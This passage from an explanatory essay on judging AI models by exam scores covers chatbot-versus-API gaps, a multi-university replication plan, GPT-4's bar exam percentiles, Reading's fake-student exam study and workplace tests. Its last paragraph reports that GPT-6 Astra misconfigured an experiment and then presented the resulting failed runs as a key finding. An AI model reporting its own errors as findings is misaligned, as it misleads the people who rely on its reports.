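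Agreement was lowest where the models' scores were closest. The correlation was 0.11 on MMLU, where all seven models scored between about 92% and 96%, compared with 0.96 on a knowledge test where scores ranged from 12% to 63%. Small chance differences can reorder models that score almost the same, so the MMLU result is weak evidence that the chatbot changes which model is best. The drop in average scores is better evidence that the route affects scores.

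Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chatbot results through the API. Adding publicly circulated versions of the chatbots' hidden instructions reduced the typical size of the gap between the two only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the temperature had no clear effect on accuracy, and changing the reasoning budget had a small effect in only one case. The companies may also use slightly different versions of a model for the chatbot and the API, but the researchers couldn't check this.

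Other evaluators therefore cannot correct an API score by subtracting the 3.4 points. The UK study of mathematics exams also used the API, although its question was about students using chatbots. For a claim about chatbot use, it is safer to run at least part of the test through the chatbot itself.

### A replication across universities

A study to measure whether results transfer would use the same test blueprint at several universities. The following plan is for first-year statistics and three related courses.

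1. Recruit at least five universities, and ten if possible, with the same four courses at each. With only three, the formula for a new case replaces 1.96 with 12.7, which makes the estimate useless.
2. Agree on one blueprint for each course, with fixed shares for topics, question types and cognitive levels. Each university fills it with its own unpublished questions, in its usual style and notation.
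3. Add 20 shared questions to every version of a course's test. Where the language differs, have a local teacher check the translation, and run the original wording as well.
4. Run the same model versions in the same week, by the same route and with the same settings. Repeat a sample of the questions through the chatbot if the claim is about students or other ordinary users.
5. Have local markers grade the answers by their own rules, without knowing which model wrote them. Send a fifth of the answers to markers at another university as well.
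6. Repeat the test with the following year's questions, using the same model versions if they are still available.

Exchanging answers between markers helps separate the difficulty of an exam from the strictness of its marking. If every university marked only its own tests, a low score could mean either a hard exam or strict marking, and there would be no way to tell which from the data. Brennan describes the same problem for essays, where if each question has its own set of raters, their strictness can't be separated from their reactions to that question.

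The shared questions help to find the cause of a difference in scores between universities. Suppose a model scores 78% on the shared statistics questions at every university, but its scores on the local questions are 76%, 74%, 77%, 73% and 52%. Marking is then unlikely to explain the 52%, and the next step is to check the syllabus, the style of question and whether the other universities' past papers are online. If the fifth university also gave lower marks on the shared questions, the exchanged answers would show whether its markers were stricter.

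The published results should give a score for every course at every university, because an average of 70% would hide the 52% score. They should also estimate how much scores vary between courses and between universities, with intervals. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* describes how marks on individual items can also be used to check statistically whether a test measures one coherent ability or partly reflects things like answer format and contamination. With enough models, other researchers could run that check separately for each university.

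Few builders can organise a study this large. Two universities can still exchange questions and markers to check whether a result from one holds at the other, although they can't estimate how much universities vary in general. A builder with access to only one university should name it in the claim, along with the course, the year, the language and how the model was accessed, as in "75% on University X's 2026 statistics questions, in English, through the API".

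## Comparing model scores with student grades and real work

Most readers can interpret a model's score of 75% on one university's statistics questions more easily if they know that the students averaged 62%, because the average shows how hard the questions were. Evidence from outside the exam is needed to show that the model can do whatever a student with 75% can do, though the comparison can lead readers to assume it.

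### Why a pass means something for a student

A statistics exam doesn't test whether a student would notice a patient's age typed as 430, or would ask a client what a survey is for. Employers still have some reason to expect this of a student who passed. A three-hour exam is useful only because, in people, many untested skills usually accompany the tested ones. The skills go together because students learn the formulas while handling data and have years of ordinary experience to draw on.

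Suppose exam marks and supervisors' later ratings have a correlation of 0.5 among a course's graduates. Graduates whose marks are one standard deviation above the mean would then get ratings averaging about half a standard deviation above the mean. This prediction may not hold for a language model, because the correlation describes only those graduates. A model trained on thousands of solved problems but few examples of people cleaning up messy data could get the same mark with much weaker practical skills. It could also have stronger skills, for instance in programming, so the mark alone doesn't show whether the prediction is too high or too low.

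The inference from marks to knowledge can fail for people too. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* gives the example of a candidate who sees the exam paper the night before. Examiners disqualify that candidate however high the mark, because it no longer shows what the candidate knows.

In the Illinois control-systems course, ChatGPT scored above the class average on exams but well below it on projects. A student with the same exam scores would probably have done at least average work on the projects, so even within a single course, exam scores can be a less reliable guide to a model's other work than to a student's.

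### Where the comparison goes wrong

Before asking about work, an evaluator has to make sure that the model and the students took comparable tests.

| What differs | How it misleads | Fairer version |
|---|---|---|
| Reference group | People resitting a failed exam make the model look better | Name the group and publish its spread of marks |
| Time limit | Students lose marks on questions they could have finished | Report how many students ran out of time |
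| Allowed materials | Students work from memory while the model has web search or notes | Give both the same materials |
| Missing parts | The students' grade includes a lab or essay that the model skipped | Compare marks on the same items only |
| Marking | Markers know which answers are the model's, or use a different standard | Mix the answers and mark them blind |

The time limit is the hardest of these to equalise. A three-hour limit hardly constrains a model that can finish in minutes, and cutting its reasoning short would change what the exam tests. The right limit depends on what the comparison is for. Students should get extra time if the aim is to compare understanding, but the model's speed should count when the question is what each can produce in an afternoon.

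### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored in the top 10% on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for lawyers that many US states share. Half the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks. According to *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024), GPT-4 finished the exam in six minutes, compared with the 12 hours it takes people.

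GPT-4's reported score was 298 out of 400, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, looked for the source of the percentile OpenAI had reported. He explains in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) that OpenAI cited none and that the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The most likely source was a footnote in a draft paper by the researchers who had run the test, which mentioned a chart from a recent sitting. A chart for the February 2019 sitting in Illinois puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

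Most people who take the bar exam in February failed it the previous July. On the Illinois charts, the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez ranked the same GPT-4 score against four different groups of test takers.

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
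| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. The step from the third row to the fourth is simple. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark. Removing them leaves 69% of the group, and GPT-4 beat 62 − 31 = 31 percentage points of those, so its percentile among people who passed is

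31 / 69 ≈ 45%

Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead of the 45th, but the paper's conversion table lists the 48th for a score of 300, so the 45th fits a score of 298 better.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as favouring a comparison with first-time candidates, or with those who passed if the point is to compare GPT-4 with lawyers. Even the scores of those who passed are an imperfect measure of lawyers' ability. Candidates gain almost nothing professionally by scoring above the pass mark, so many may have stopped studying once they felt sure of passing.

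The claim that GPT-4 passed the bar exam can be checked from its score alone. The score was well above a pass mark of 270, and ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* notes that it also cleared Arizona's higher mark of 273.

The written score is the least reliable part of the result. Official graders use a detailed rubric and first practise on 30 essays until their marks agree. GPT-4's graders were lawyers, but they reported no rubric and no training in bar grading, and at first they knew whose answers they were marking. They compared the essays with good answers published by the state of Maryland, but the marks those answers received are unknown. Independent lawyers later marked samples without knowing who wrote them and were at least as generous, which is some reassurance. If the true written score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall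 from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on the written half, but it would still pass the exam as a whole.

A small difference in score can also produce a large difference in percentile where many candidates have similar scores. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, then varied the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the questions right with a bare instruction and 79.5% with worked examples and a more detailed prompt. That 8.6-point gain moved it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time candidates.

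GPT-4 saw far more legal text in training than any candidate has read, so its marks are weaker evidence of the legal reasoning that candidates need to make up for what they don't know. Martínez adds that GPT-4 in effect took a closed-book exam with the book open, which slightly overstates its advantage, because a model can misremember a rule just as a student can.

According to VnExpress's *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers rejected the lower percentile. The table explains most of the disagreement, since a score of 298 can be at either the 90th or the 62nd percentile. The finding about essays is also largely out of date, given later models' grades on Maryland's law-school exams. It remains unclear how much such grades reveal about legal practice.

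### Reading's fake students

A study at the University of Reading avoided most of the bar exam's marking problems by submitting AI answers through the university's ordinary exam system. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) used 33 fake student accounts to submit 63 exams written by GPT-4. The exams were for five psychology modules in summer 2023, and real students made 1,134 submissions. Students took the exams at home and could use books and the internet.

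The team gave GPT-4 each question with a standard prompt that asked for references and a suitable length. They submitted the answers almost unchanged and discarded none. Four of the five modules were from the first two years of the degree and had short-answer or essay exams, and the fifth was a final-year module with an essay exam. The markers did not know about the study, although they had guidance on spotting misconduct and ChatGPT was constantly in the news.

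Markers flagged four of the 63 submissions for any kind of concern, leaving 94% undetected. Only two of the four flags mentioned AI. The sample is small, but detection was poor even at the top of the 95% Wilson interval for the detection rate, which runs from about 2.5% to 15%.

On average, the AI submissions scored just over half a degree classification higher than the students' work, or a little more than five percentage points. Only 16% of student submissions beat the typical AI grade on the same module. In the final-year module, however, AI grades were towards the bottom of the range, though there were only three AI submissions. Scarfe and colleagues also calculated an 83.4% chance that the AI submissions would outperform an equal number of randomly chosen student ones. This was nearly certain in four modules but had a 19% chance in the fifth, so the overall figure is close to the average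 across modules but doesn't represent any one of them well.

Some of the real students had probably used AI too, as the researchers suspect. The study therefore compares unedited GPT-4 answers with student submissions that may not all be unaided work.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 could earn high marks on these exams under normal marking, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 could do a psychologist's work. It also makes high marks weaker evidence of what students have learned, because someone who learned very little may now get a high mark on an unsupervised exam. Supervising the exams would restore some of their value as evidence about students, but wouldn't make them better evidence about models.

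### Critics and defenders of exam scores

Soon after GPT-4's launch, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against using professional exams as benchmarks. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, begins with contamination, but its argument also applies to questions the model has never seen. Even a new bar exam question resembles old ones more than it resembles a lawyer's work. Training on old questions can therefore raise a model's exam score more than its usefulness, even if no question has leaked.

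Their other main argument is that professional exams give too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to practical skills that are hard to test in a standard format. Language models are best at subject knowledge, so an exam that slightly misjudges people, who mostly have both knowledge and practical skills, could misjudge a model badly. Reiter (2025), in *benchmarks distract us from what matters*, cites a supporting review of AI in law, which reports that the abilities that would matter most in legal work are the hardest to measure.

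Narayanan and Kapoor would rather see studies of professionals doing their jobs with AI tools. Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) accepts benchmarks as measures of progress in AI methods but not in applications. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) says that benchmarks can understate as well as overstate what a deployed model can do, partly because evaluators run them on small budgets and short tasks. It recommends adding long, messy real-world tasks.

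Defenders of exam scores can accept nearly all of these criticisms. Their best argument is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* relies on this pattern to combine many benchmarks into a single scale. GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3.5, and their bar exam results in 2023 reflected this. GPT-3.5 scored at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates and GPT-4 at the 62nd.

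Exams also cost little to run, and anyone can give the same questions to every new model. Real tasks need expert graders, and one firm's results are hard to compare with another's. A low exam score can rule out a weak model, even if exams can't be used to choose among strong ones. For example, a model that doesn't know contract law is unlikely to draft a sound contract without help.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Defenders are mostly comparing models across a wide range of ability, and evidence that exam scores support such comparisons doesn't settle the critics' question of whether a particular model can do a particular job. The critics had little data on real work in 2023, and they showed that exam scores could mislead but not how often they do.

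### Two tied models, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives models tasks from its own office, such as planning research or designing graphics, and grades the results as it would an employee's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the standard on average, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index. None of the six models tested met the full standard on any task.

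A month earlier, the index had been a better guide to the result. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the preceding models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65%. Their index scores were also close, at 164 and 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Models with similar index scores therefore did equally well at work in that round but very differently in the next.

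The gap shows that models with nearly equal scores on a broad index can differ greatly on particular work. It doesn't show that exam scores are useless, partly because the index includes much besides exams. The first round had 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the second round had about as many, and the gap between the models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the standard error of the average gap would be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then probably be real, but its size would be very uncertain.

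Nor can six models show how well an index predicts work in general. For a correlation *r* between index and work scores across *n* models, the usual approximate interval comes from

½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)) ± 1.96 / √(*n* − 3)

converted back to the correlation scale. With six models, an observed correlation of 0.8 has an interval from about −0.03 to 0.98. With 30 models, it would run from 0.62 to 0.90. An evaluator who wants to use exam scores to predict performance in a job needs results from far more models than most workplace tests include.

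Which model ranks first also depends on the tasks tested. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, though they found it poor at software engineering. A buyer relying on Epoch's tasks would instead choose Fable 5.2. Tests of real work therefore still have the sampling problem that exams have, because each set of tasks represents only certain jobs.

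A score of 65% also means something different at work than in an exam. In many courses it is a comfortable pass, but Hong and colleagues count it as a failed task because a manager would send the work back and someone would have to find and fix the mistakes. Most of the 65% may come from the easier parts of the task. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

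### Theorems that no exam contains

Mathematics provides another kind of outside evidence. In November 2026, physicists affirmed the computer-checked version of OpenAI's proof about Yang-Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces between subatomic particles (Linford, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, 2026). The same month, a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model took until the third day to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008 (Linford, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, 2026).

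No model could have recalled these proofs from an exam or a textbook, because nobody had found them before. They disprove the claim that language models can only repeat stored answers, so critics can't dismiss a high exam score on that ground alone. But a model that can prove a new theorem may still answer the coin question from memory, as a professional mathematician might, so the proofs don't show whether a particular exam score came from reasoning or memory.

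The conditions were also very different from those of an exam. A system that works for days can try many approaches and use a proof checker to reject the ones that fail, but no such checker exists for an essay or a business plan. Success at research mathematics is therefore limited evidence of how well a system would do work that is hard to check.

These abilities can differ widely within one model, as they do in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and had already helped to solve long-open mathematical problems. In Epoch's October tests, the same model ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An employer would be unlikely to check for such a mistake in the work of a human mathematician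 of that standard.
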